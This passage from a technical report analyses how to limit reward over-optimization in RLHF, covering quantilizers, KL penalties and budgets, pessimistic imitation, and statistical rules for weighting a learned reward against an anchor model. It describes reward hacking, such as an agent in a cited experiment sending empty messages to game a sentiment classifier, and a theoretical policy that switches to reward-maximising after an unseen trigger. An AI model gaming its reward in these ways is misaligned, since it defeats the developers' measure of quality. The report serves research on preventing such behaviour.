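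In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how unreliable a reward model becomes on unfamiliar answers. They gave the reward model a second output, which learned to imitate the answers in the reward model's own training data. An answer counted as unsupported if it contained any token that this second output ruled out. The reward model picked the better of two answers 75.91% of the time when the answers were supported and 58.10% when they were not, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported answers also rose as training went on. An imitation policy can therefore help show where the reward is accurate, even if the policy's probabilities are a poor guide to quality.

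### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple rule of this kind, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer ranks the anchor's possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the anchor's probabilities. A developer could approximate this with a language model by drawing 100 answers from the anchor, keeping the ten with the highest learned reward and returning one of them at random (q = 0.1).

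Let D(a) be the anchor's probability of an answer and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The top fraction has a total probability of q under the anchor, so rescaling it to sum to 1 means dividing by q. Answers in the top fraction get Q(a) = D(a)/q, an answer on the boundary may get less, and the rest get zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every answer. If h(a) is the harm an answer does, and h(a) is never negative, then

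Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·h(a)

If the anchor gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100. It reaches that rate only if the reward model ranks every harmful answer in the top 1%. The bound holds however inaccurate the reward model is.

No rule with the same guarantee earns a higher expected learned reward than a quantilizer. If a policy gave some answer more than 1/q times as often as the anchor does, and that answer caused all of the anchor's harm, the policy would break the bound. Any policy with the guarantee must therefore give each answer a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected reward within these caps by filling them from the highest-reward answer downwards.

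A limit on KL divergence is much looser, because it caps the average of the log probability ratios and not each ratio. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the anchor, but a different policy with the same divergence could give the harmful answers 57% of the time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee extends from harm to overall value. It treats true value as the learned reward plus a missing part that the reward doesn't measure. The guarantee requires a limit on how far the reward can underrate an answer. Suppose the missing part is +100 for half of the anchor's answers and −100 for the other half. It averages zero, so the anchor looks safe, but if the reward ranks the −100 half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives only answers from that half. Carey proves that if the missing part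 has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Reward models trained on human preferences make errors in both directions, so the 1/q bound is more useful for a specific harm than for overall quality.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three, but one clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. A shortage of demonstrations may have contributed, since Carey had 3,835 for hopping but only 380 for pinball, and the top 1% of 380 is about four games.

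MIRI's summary lists other weaknesses, including poor behaviour in repeated games and a strong dependence on the choice of anchor. Repetition weakens the bound because the caps on each decision multiply. Ten decisions in a row at q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the anchor, so a developer should apply the rule to whole answers rather than tokens. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by adding a term to the reward function, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

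### When the anchor only imitates the trusted policy

Quantilizers and KL limits are only as safe as the anchor, and a language model's anchor only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approximation can make a KL limit unreliable.

Let τ be the trusted policy, π₀ the imitation of it and π the policy in training. If KL(π‖τ) is finite, π never does anything that τ would never do. Imitation learning makes KL(τ‖π₀) small and the penalty makes KL(π‖π₀) small, but these don't imply that KL(π‖τ) is small. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. KL(τ‖π₀) is then about 0.001, so the imitation is excellent. But if π always takes that action, KL(π‖π₀) is only log 1000, or about 6.9, while its divergence from the people's policy, KL(π‖τ), is infinite.

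Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian imitator has this problem, so better imitation alone would not solve it. Such an imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighted by their plausibility. In the proof the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Any program that predicts people well can be extended with an instruction to switch to maximising reward after some event that has never happened. The original and extended programs make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no data collected before then can distinguish them. If the instruction takes 30 bits (an illustrative figure), a policy that makes the switch incurs a one-time penalty of at most 30·log 2, or about 21, however long it goes on maximising reward.

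More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They don't reject KL divergence as a measure, since a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, that limit would let only reward-maximising actions become more likely.

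Their experiment used the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the anchor. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 per 256-token chat. The agent learned to send empty messages, and the student often did the same. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. The agent's first few empty messages used much of the allowed divergence, but later ones added little because Mixtral continued the pattern.

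GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the untrained model's chats over those of agents with a total divergence budget of 10 in 84.7% of comparisons, and over those of agents with a budget of 20 in 88.7%. Longer chats with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty lines were about as frequent as in shorter chats with a budget of 10, and more frequent with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

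A budget of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that the anchor does once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so they think the agent moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. This is a guess about the training data. The experiment supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

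The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person for help.

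If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so any policy diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the demonstrator. Limiting a policy's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. The developer can make the true description as likely to be included as desired by keeping less plausible hypotheses too, but more hypotheses mean more disagreement and more requests for help.

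The requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but someone must be available to answer them. Nobody knows how to compute even a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards such an approximation, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic. They accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

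### A weighted sum from a worst-case argument

Pessimism can also lead back to a weighted sum. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy that does best when an imagined opponent chooses the reward model:

max over π, min over r, of η·[average r under π − average r under a baseline − β·KL(π‖π₀)] + L(r)

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the annotators' comparisons. The opponent chooses a reward r that makes the policy look bad compared with the baseline, but L(r) penalizes rewards that contradict the annotators. This leaves the opponent little freedom where there are many comparisons and a great deal where there are none. A larger η lets it contradict the data more.

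Under certain regularity conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. The best policy for a given reward is then the KL-penalised optimum from the start of the report, so r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z, and the penalised average reward is β·log Z. Subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels log Z and leaves −β times the baseline's average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Since π₀ is fixed, the objective to minimise becomes

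ηβ·(average of −log π(y) over the baseline's answers) + L(β·log(π/π₀))

The first term is an ordinary imitation loss, and the second is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues use the annotators' preferred answers as the baseline.

They illustrate the effect with three answers, a, b and c, whose true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison in which a beats b. The DPO loss is smallest when b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c, so training may give half of the probability to c, the worst answer, which no annotator saw. The imitation term moves all of the probability to a.

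The imitation weight ηβ reflects how severe a worst case the developer wants to guard against, not how accurate the anchor is, even though the result looks like an average. In the theory, η and β each shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, so quadrupling the data cuts the imitation weight to a quarter. With these settings, the policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

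Liu and colleagues chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on held-out data, so in practice they still estimated the weight. GPT-4 preferred their models to DPO models in 56% of comparisons for one model family and 54% for another. With 150 prompts in each test, chance could produce leads of this size. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a larger benchmark, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first family and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

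*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the pessimism into the reward model. Training worked much better with a KL penalty when the reward model was an ordinary one, but better without the penalty when it was pessimistic. The penalty seems to have been compensating for answers that the ordinary model overrated, and it hurt training once those scores were lower.

### Demonstrations as a target for the reward

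A limit can apply to the reward instead of the policy. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, score a human-written answer to each prompt and train the policy to match that score. The training signal is

−(r(y) − r(y_demo))²

If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 4 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 9 gets −25, so exploiting the reward model no longer increases the reward.

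In one experiment, Rita and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews. Maximising the reward without a penalty gave nearly perfect scores but very unnatural text. Matching the demonstrations' rewards gave text about as natural as imitation did, and more of the reviews were positive. A KL penalty could do as well, but only after a search over coefficients. The reviews were best at β = 0.1, while their rewards were closest to the demonstrations' at β = 0.3.

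The results for summaries show that a target controls only what the reward measures. The trained model's average reward was 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries were 138 tokens long and the demonstrations about 40. When Rita and colleagues added a target for length, the summaries shrank to 39 tokens. Unpenalised maximisation did no visible harm on this task. It reached a reward of 5.64, and a language model acting as judge rated its summaries more natural than the demonstrations, so the target gave up reward for little apparent benefit. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt, reproduces any bias in the demonstrations' scores, and never targets a higher reward than the demonstrations received.

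### How far a limit is equivalent to a penalty

Supporters of averaging can reply that somebody also has to set the strength of a limit, which is true of quantilizers. If the reward never underrates an answer, a quantilizer's true value is at least the average reward of the top fraction q minus k/q, where k is the anchor's average unmeasured harm. Suppose the anchor's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and k is 0.05.

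| q | Average reward | Largest possible harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 5.0 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40.0 |

The best q here is 0.1, and it would be 0.2 if k were four times as large. Choosing q well therefore requires estimating the anchor's harm, but not the reward's variance or its correlation with the anchor.

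The reply is stronger for KL limits. Suppose a developer maximises average reward while keeping KL(π‖π₀) at or below a budget B. By Lagrange duality, every budget that restricts the policy has a penalty coefficient β for which maximising average reward minus β·KL produces the same policy. This β is the rate at which the highest achievable average reward rises as the budget increases.

The same relation applies to limits on other scores. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) combines several reward models and keeps each within the range where it is still a useful guide. The weights on the reward models are the Lagrange multipliers of those limits.

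The reply is correct for a known reward and a single KL budget. But the matching coefficient depends on the reward, which a developer doesn't know before training the reward model and may not understand afterwards. In the earlier example, the anchor gives a familiar answer a probability of 0.8 and a new one 0.2. If the new answer's reward is higher by 1, a coefficient of β = 1 and a KL budget of 0.109 both give it a probability of 0.40. The table shows what happens as the reward model increasingly overrates the new answer.

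| Reward gap in favour of the new answer | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with a KL budget of 0.109 | β that matches the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 65% | 40% | 2 |
| 5 | 97% | 40% | 5 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 40% | 10 |

A fixed budget limits how far the policy can move from the anchor, however large the error in the learned reward, whereas under a fixed penalty the policy moves further as the error grows. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that works like a budget, holding the divergence near a target. However, a budget restrains the policy just as much when a large difference in learned reward is real.

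A quantilizer caps each answer's probability separately, so duality gives it a separate multiplier for each answer, and no single KL coefficient is equivalent to it. Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. The penalty therefore offers a similar guarantee, but only when rewards are bounded. This limitation matters most if reward errors are heavy-tailed, as a later section explains.

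Duality also describes the best policy, which training may not find. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that practical methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), such methods guarantee only that the limit holds on average over the policies produced during training, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model in the way this requires. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that stays at zero until expected harm exceeds the limit. Cohen and colleagues found that once their agent had discovered a high-reward strategy, the usual KL penalty was too weak to matter, and a penalty strong enough to stop the strategy kept the agent from learning anything. They built the KL budget into the policy network instead.

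Dai and colleagues compared a limit with penalties directly. Their method gives tokens outside the reward model's training data the lowest possible value and leaves the values of all other tokens unchanged. With this limit, true value, as scored by a larger reward model, kept rising even when the policy was far from its starting point, whereas with KL penalties of several strengths it began to fall at shorter distances. They explain that the region near the starting policy doesn't match the region where the reward model is accurate, so no single penalty coefficient can allow all the safe answers and exclude the rest. Their limit still requires someone to choose how small a probability counts as zero, because a language model gives every token some probability.

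## How much data it takes to set the weight

Whether to estimate the anchor weight depends first on how many gold labels the developer has. In simple cases, about ten are enough for an estimated weight to beat equal weights. With none, the developer has to set the weight from the disagreement between the reward and the anchor.

### With gold labels

Suppose the two scores share a scale and the developer has gold labels for m answers. For each answer, let d be the anchor's score minus the reward's score, and let e be the gold label minus the best mixture of the two. Rearranging the definition of the mixture gives

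(gold label − reward) = λ\*·d + e

The best weight λ\* is therefore the slope of a regression line through the origin, and e is the scatter around the line. The least-squares estimate from the earlier section becomes

λ̂ = λ\* + Σd·e/Σd²

At the best weight, d·e averages zero, since otherwise a small change in the weight would reduce the error. If the size of e is also unrelated to d, the variance of λ̂ is about MSE(λ\*)/(m·D), where D is the average of d². Missing the best weight costs D times the squared miss, so

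expected cost of estimating the weight = D·var(λ̂) ≈ MSE(λ\*)/m

D cancels because a large disagreement makes a wrong weight more costly but also makes the right weight easier to find.

In the running example, the reward has variance 4, the anchor has variance 1 and a bias of 1, and the smallest possible error is 1.33. Equal weights add 0.17 to that. Estimating the weight from m labels adds about 1.33/m, which is less than 0.17 when m is more than eight. This approximation slightly understates the added error for small m. If d and e follow normal distributions centred on zero, the exact added error is MSE(λ\*)/(m − 2), and the two methods have equal error at ten labels.

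More generally, if the default weight's error is a fraction x above the minimum, the break-even number is 2 + 1/x. The table gives this number for equal weights when the errors are unrelated.

| Ratio of the components' mean squared errors | Extra error from equal weights | Gold labels at which estimation breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2% | 442 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 26 |
| 2 (the running example) | 12.5% | 10 |
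| 3 | 33% | 5 |

These numbers assume that the labels are exact, independent and taken from the same kind of answers the weight will be used on. Noise in the labels adds to e. If the labels were as noisy as the reward, with a variance of 4, the break-even number in the running example would rise from 10 to 34. Ten answers to one prompt also count for fewer than ten labels if their errors are correlated.

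Demonstrating that the estimated weight is better than equal weights takes far more labels than estimating a weight that is. In this example, a developer would need about 270 test labels to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the best weight and equal weights.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how much accuracy is lost by estimating the weight from data in a closely related problem, where a researcher estimates an average from n gold labels and a very large number of model-generated labels. A popular method, PPI++, uses the gold labels to estimate how much weight the model-generated ones deserve. Its developers' claim that it always improves on using the gold labels alone is proved only as n becomes large. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that it helps only if the correlation between model-generated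 and gold labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 gold labels and 0.14 for 50.

Real data can require more labels than the formula for normal data implies. On a dataset of protein predictions from AlphaFold, the correlation was 0.81, so the formula implies a gain from four labels onwards. The actual gain began at ten, or at 20 when the researchers used separate halves of the labels to fit the weight and to estimate the average. The break-even numbers in the table are therefore probably optimistic. Using the same labels for both purposes also made the confidence intervals too narrow. With 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

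### Why estimated weights still lose

Forecasters with decades of data often do no better than a simple average, partly because they combine many forecasts and so have many weights to estimate. Under the same assumptions, fitting k free weights adds k·MSE(λ\*)/(m − k − 1) to the mean squared error. A developer with ten reward models and an anchor has ten free weights, and needs 91 labels to beat a default that is 12.5% above the minimum, compared with 10 labels for a single weight.

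Qian and colleagues cite a more general result that does not require unbiased forecasts or stable errors. With K forecasts and a long record of T outcomes, the unavoidable added error from seeking the best mixture scales roughly as K·log(1 + T/K)/T. The added error from trying to match the best single forecast is only about log(K)/T. The difference is small for one reward and one anchor but large for a panel of 50 economists.

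The default weight may also be nearly optimal already, as it is for professional forecasters of similar skill. In the table, when one component's error is only 10% larger than the other's, estimating the weight takes 442 labels to break even, and more labels add almost nothing.

Labels can be expensive too. A few hundred cost little where an answer key exists, and Wang and colleagues fitted their SLOP weights on 200 problems. An expert's verdict on a legal memo or a long proof costs much more. If the best weight differs between kinds of prompt, each kind needs its own labels, so 20 kinds need about 200 labels in the running example.

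More labels do not help if they come from answers unlike those the weight will be used on. Suppose the developer labels only easy questions, on which the reward's variance is 1 instead of 4. The estimated anchor weight then converges to 1/3. On the harder questions, where the best weight is 2/3, using 1/3 raises the combination's error variance by 6·(1/3)², or 0.67, and labeling more easy questions does not reduce this increase. Equal weights would raise it by a quarter as much.

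Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a similar result in a language model. They turned a 26-billion-parameter model into a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct, and corrected its probabilities with a two-parameter formula. On fixed test data, the correction reached its best quality with about 100 labels. For training, they fitted it on 1,024 labelled answers that other models had written to maths problems, then froze it. The judge worked well on the ordinary training problems. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed before training, it gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. There were plenty of labels to fit two parameters, but they didn't represent the hard problems well enough. The experiment calibrated a reward without weighing it against an anchor, but the same difficulty would arise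 in setting that weight.

The developer therefore has to decide which answers to label. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the result of reinforcement learning by combining existing policies, fits its weights by regression on a small calibration set. The answers in that set come from the reference model, or from the policies being combined if those are far from the reference. A developer setting an anchor weight could similarly label answers from the anchor and from a partly trained policy.

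### With no gold labels

Without gold labels, the developer has two scores and perhaps an estimate of how noisy each one is. Oberst and colleagues point out that, for a single quantity, no way of combining an unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one is more accurate than the unbiased estimate alone at every level of bias. For example, the biased estimate could be a constant chosen without looking at the data. The constant contains no information about the true value, so using it can't improve accuracy for every possible true value. Formally, for a single normal mean, no estimator has a lower mean squared error than the sample average at every true value.

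Setting the weight is hard in practice because the only evidence about the bias is the gap between the two estimates. If their errors are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the true value.

Since every method must do worse than the unbiased estimate at some levels of bias, Oberst and colleagues ask where this happens and by how much. Their performance curve plots the combined estimate's mean squared error, divided by that of the unbiased estimate, against the unknown bias. The combination helps where the curve is below 1, and the bias at which it crosses 1 is called the bias threshold. The curve's lowest and highest points give the best and worst cases, and its right-hand end shows whether the method ignores the biased estimate when the bias is very large.

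The researchers' own method is the plug-in estimator mentioned earlier, which inserts the squared gap into the formula for λ\* in place of the squared bias:

λ̂ = (σ_u² − σ_bu)/((u − b)² + σ_u² + σ_b² − 2σ_bu)

where u and b are the two estimates and the variances and covariance are themselves estimated. If the reward scores an answer 8 and the anchor scores it 5, with variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, the anchor gets a weight of 4/(9 + 5), or 0.29. The rule is cautious. The squared gap already includes the noise of both estimates, and the formula adds that noise again, which lowers the anchor's weight.

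Oberst and colleagues simulated each estimate as the average of n draws from a normal distribution, with n between 500 and 4,000. The variance of a draw ranged from 1 to 16 for the unbiased estimate and from 0 to 16 for the biased one, and the correlation between the two ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. They raised the bias from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.002 and repeated each setting 10,000 times.

In the setting described most fully, n is 1,000, both variances are 1 and the correlation is zero, so each estimate has a standard error of 1/√n, or about 0.03. The plug-in estimator beat the unbiased estimate when the bias was below about 2/√n. It and nearly all the other methods tested did the most harm when the bias was between about 3/√n and 5/√n, where it is hard to detect.

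The table gives mean squared errors for this setting, scaled so that the unbiased estimate's error is 1. They come from the formulas with known variances and show the same pattern as the simulations.

| Bias, in standard errors | Best weight | Plug-in weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 2.75 |
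| 4 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 25.50 |

The plug-in estimator gives up almost half of the possible gain when there is no bias, but it never does much damage. With independent errors, it moves the estimate away from the reward by λ̂ times the gap. This shift is at most half of the reward's standard error because, when the gap is large, the weight falls faster than the gap grows. Oberst and colleagues use this bound to prove that the error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate. The worst case in the table is 1.13 times.

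De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter*, give a different argument for the same weight. They prove that in large samples the weight's largest possible gain over the unbiased estimate exceeds its largest possible loss. In the table, the largest gain is 0.27 and the largest loss is 0.13.

A single gap still contains very little information. In the running example, the plug-in estimator's expected error is about 2.5, compared with 4 for the reward alone and 1.5 for equal weights. A weight fitted on three gold labels would do about as well.

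Oberst and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data resembling SPRINT, a trial of blood-pressure targets. They combined a trial of 9,361 patients with 100,000 observational records in which patients with kidney disease were more likely to get the intensive treatment. Mixing helped until the odds of intensive treatment were about 2.7 times as high for those patients as for the others. With more observational records, mixing stopped helping at a slightly lower ratio. An anchor trained on more text could have the same problem, because the formula would give it more weight even though its bias remained.

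### Other ways to use the gap

Oberst and colleagues compared the plug-in estimator with four alternatives. The first, a shrinkage rule, leaves the extra noise terms out of the denominator. It needs a cap on the weight, because in the test without one it never beat the unbiased estimate. Cheng and Cai (2021) multiply the squared gap by a factor below 1, which gives the biased estimate more weight. This improves the best-case result but makes the worst case worse. Yang and colleagues (2020) test whether the two estimates differ significantly and combine them only if they don't. Chen and colleagues (2021) use soft-thresholding, which treats a small gap as noise. When the gap is larger, the method shifts the result toward the biased estimate by the same amount as at the cut-off. That shift remains however large the bias becomes, so the error never returns to 1.

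With the tuning the researchers chose, the plug-in estimator had the highest bias threshold in every simulated setting. No other estimator beat it in both the best and the worst case.

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) evaluate soft-thresholding more favourably in *Adapting to Misspecification*. They compare each method's error with that of an oracle that knows how large the bias could be. In their main example, the effect of newspapers on voter turnout, a steadier but possibly biased estimate is 0.26 percentage points per newspaper (standard error 0.09), and an unbiased one is 0.43 (standard error 0.14). The best possible method without that knowledge has at most 44% more error than the oracle. Soft-thresholding has at most 46% more, while testing first and then choosing an estimate can have 118% more.

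The two verdicts differ partly because the researchers chose different cut-offs. When the estimates are independent and have equal variance, the error from soft-thresholding at c standard errors of the gap approaches 1 + c²/2 as the bias grows. This limit is 1.2 for Armstrong and colleagues' cut-off of 0.64, and 1.9 for the cut-off of 1.31 that Oberst and colleagues used for samples of 1,000. It would be 2.9 for the conventional significance cut-off of 1.96. A developer worried mainly about a badly biased anchor should use a low cut-off or the plug-in rule.

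### How much bias a conclusion survives

If nobody can estimate the bias well, one alternative is to report how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, do this for confidence intervals. They assume that the bias is at most b times the unbiased estimate's standard error, and construct an interval around the combined estimate that is valid for every bias within that limit. A larger b gives a wider interval. The b-value is the smallest b at which the interval includes zero and the result is no longer statistically significant.

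Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. The reward-based estimate of the improvement is 1 with a standard error of 1, which is not significant. The anchor-based estimate is 2, with a tenth of the variance. Weighting the two by inverse variance gives 1.9, which would be highly significant if the anchor had no bias. The b-value is about 1.6, so the developer can still conclude that the new policy is better as long as the anchor's bias is below 1.6 standard errors of the reward estimate. If the developer thinks the bias could be 2 standard errors, the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

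Lin and colleagues recommend calculating the b-value from the soft-thresholding estimate, because its interval stays bounded as the assumed bias grows. The b-value gives the developer a specific number to argue about, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias or determine a weight. In this example, it applies to one decision, not to every answer a policy might produce.

### Pooling many answers

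A reward model scores many answers, so the developer can average the squared gaps instead of relying on a single gap. Rosenman and colleagues estimate the typical squared bias by subtracting both noise variances from this average, and they set the estimate to zero if the result is negative. In the running example, the average squared gap is 6, and subtracting 4 and 1 leaves the correct squared bias of 1.

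With 100 unlabelled answers, the average squared gap has a standard error of about 0.85 if the gaps are independent and normally distributed. An average one standard error too high or too low gives an anchor weight of 0.58 or 0.78, close to the best weight of 0.67. The expected loss is about 0.05, the same as with 27 gold labels. About four unlabelled answers, which are almost free, are therefore as useful here as one gold label.

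On these figures, shrinkage looks like the obvious choice if the earlier assumptions hold. The next table shows where each approach should do best according to the formulas above, but nobody has run this comparison on a trained language model.

| What the developer has | Approach likely to have the lowest error |
|---|---|
| More than ten or so representative gold labels, and one component at least twice as accurate as the other | Estimate the weight |
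| Fewer than about 25 labels, and components within a factor of 1.5 of each other | Fix equal weights |
| A few labels, and a record of good weights from similar projects | Estimate the weight and shrink it towards that record |
| No labels, many answers, and an unbiased reward with known noise | Shrink the rewards using the pooled gaps |
| No labels, one quantity to estimate, and an unbiased reward | Use the plug-in weight if the anchor's bias is probably under two standard errors, and otherwise the reward alone |

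### When the reward is biased too

All the methods that work without labels assume that the reward is unbiased, and this is their weakest assumption. Researchers have documented many systematic faults in learned rewards. In their review of earlier work, Agnihotri and Kapoor mention reward models that favour long answers, and language-model judges that are overconfident, react to the order of the options and can be fooled by a single token.

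If the reward has a bias ν and the anchor a bias μ, the best anchor weight becomes

λ\* = (σ_u² + ν² − μν − σ_bu)/((μ − ν)² + σ_u² + σ_b² − 2σ_bu)

A bias shared by every answer to a prompt does no harm, so ν and μ here describe one type of answer, such as confident prose. The table uses the running example with an anchor bias of 1. It compares the best weight with the weight a developer would calculate from pooled gaps if they assumed that ν is zero.

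| Reward's bias | Best anchor weight | Weight from pooled gaps | Error with the best weight | Error with the pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| −2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 12.00 |

When the reward overrates an answer type by 4, the best weight on the anchor is slightly above 1, which means subtracting a little of the reward to cancel part of the anchor's bias. The pooled rule instead counts the wide gap as the anchor's error and gives the reward 71% of the weight, which makes the resulting error six times that of the anchor alone.

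Small biases are less dangerous. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille extend their guarantee to cases where the supposedly unbiased estimate has a bias of at most 0.4 times its standard deviation and improves more slowly with extra data than the other estimate. For the reward in the running example, that would allow a bias of up to 0.8.

Regression on gold labels finds the best weight in every row because it doesn't require the reward to be right on average. It needs labels for the type of answer in question, since a sample with few confident answers provides little information about how the reward scores them. A developer can also use labels just to check whether the reward is right on average. With a noise variance of 4, about eight labels of one type give an 80% chance of detecting a reward bias of 2, and about 31 give the same chance of detecting a bias of 1.

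## Do the reward and the anchor make the same mistakes?

An anchor can correct a learned reward only where the two err differently. If both overrate the same answer, so does any weighted average of them. Some shared errors are likely. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually build the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model that serves as the anchor. When reward training starts, the two differ only in their output layers.

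### What correlation does to the mixture

Across answers to the same prompt, the error correlation (ρ) is positive if the reward and the anchor tend to overrate the same answers. A shared bias towards one type of answer affects λ\* in the same way as a positive correlation, because the covariance σ_bu enters the formula for λ\* only as part of the sum σ_bu + μν, where ν is the reward's bias and μ is the anchor's. This sum is the average product of the two errors.

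In the running example, the reward has variance 4 and no bias, and the anchor has variance 1 and a bias of 1. Their covariance is 2ρ, so λ\* = (4 − 2ρ)/(6 − 4ρ). The anchor alone has an error of 2.

| Error correlation | Best anchor weight | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights | Error with a weight of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
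| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.22 |

At ρ = 0.5, equal weights are no better than the anchor alone. At ρ = 0.9, even the best mixture improves on the anchor by less than 1%, so its weight is hardly worth estimating. According to the break-even formula for gold labels, an estimated weight beats the anchor alone after about four labels at ρ = 0, but only after about 121 at ρ = 0.9.

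A developer who assumes independence would choose a weight of 2/3. At ρ = 0.9, this choice adds only 0.15 to the smallest possible error. However, the developer would underestimate the mixture's error, because the formula gives 1.33 when the true figure is 2.13.

Without gold labels, the false confidence can be worse. Shrinkage estimates the anchor's bias from the average squared gap between the two scores, and errors that both scores share cancel out of that gap. At ρ = 0.9 the average falls from 6 to 2.4. Independent noise alone would produce 5, so the method estimates zero bias, gives the anchor 80% of the weight and predicts an error of 0.8, when the actual error is 2.0. If the developer has estimated the two noise variances well, an average squared gap below their sum is a warning of correlated errors. But this check can miss both the bias and the correlation. At ρ = 0.25 the average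 is exactly 5, the same as for an unbiased anchor with independent errors.

### How many independent sources is a group worth?

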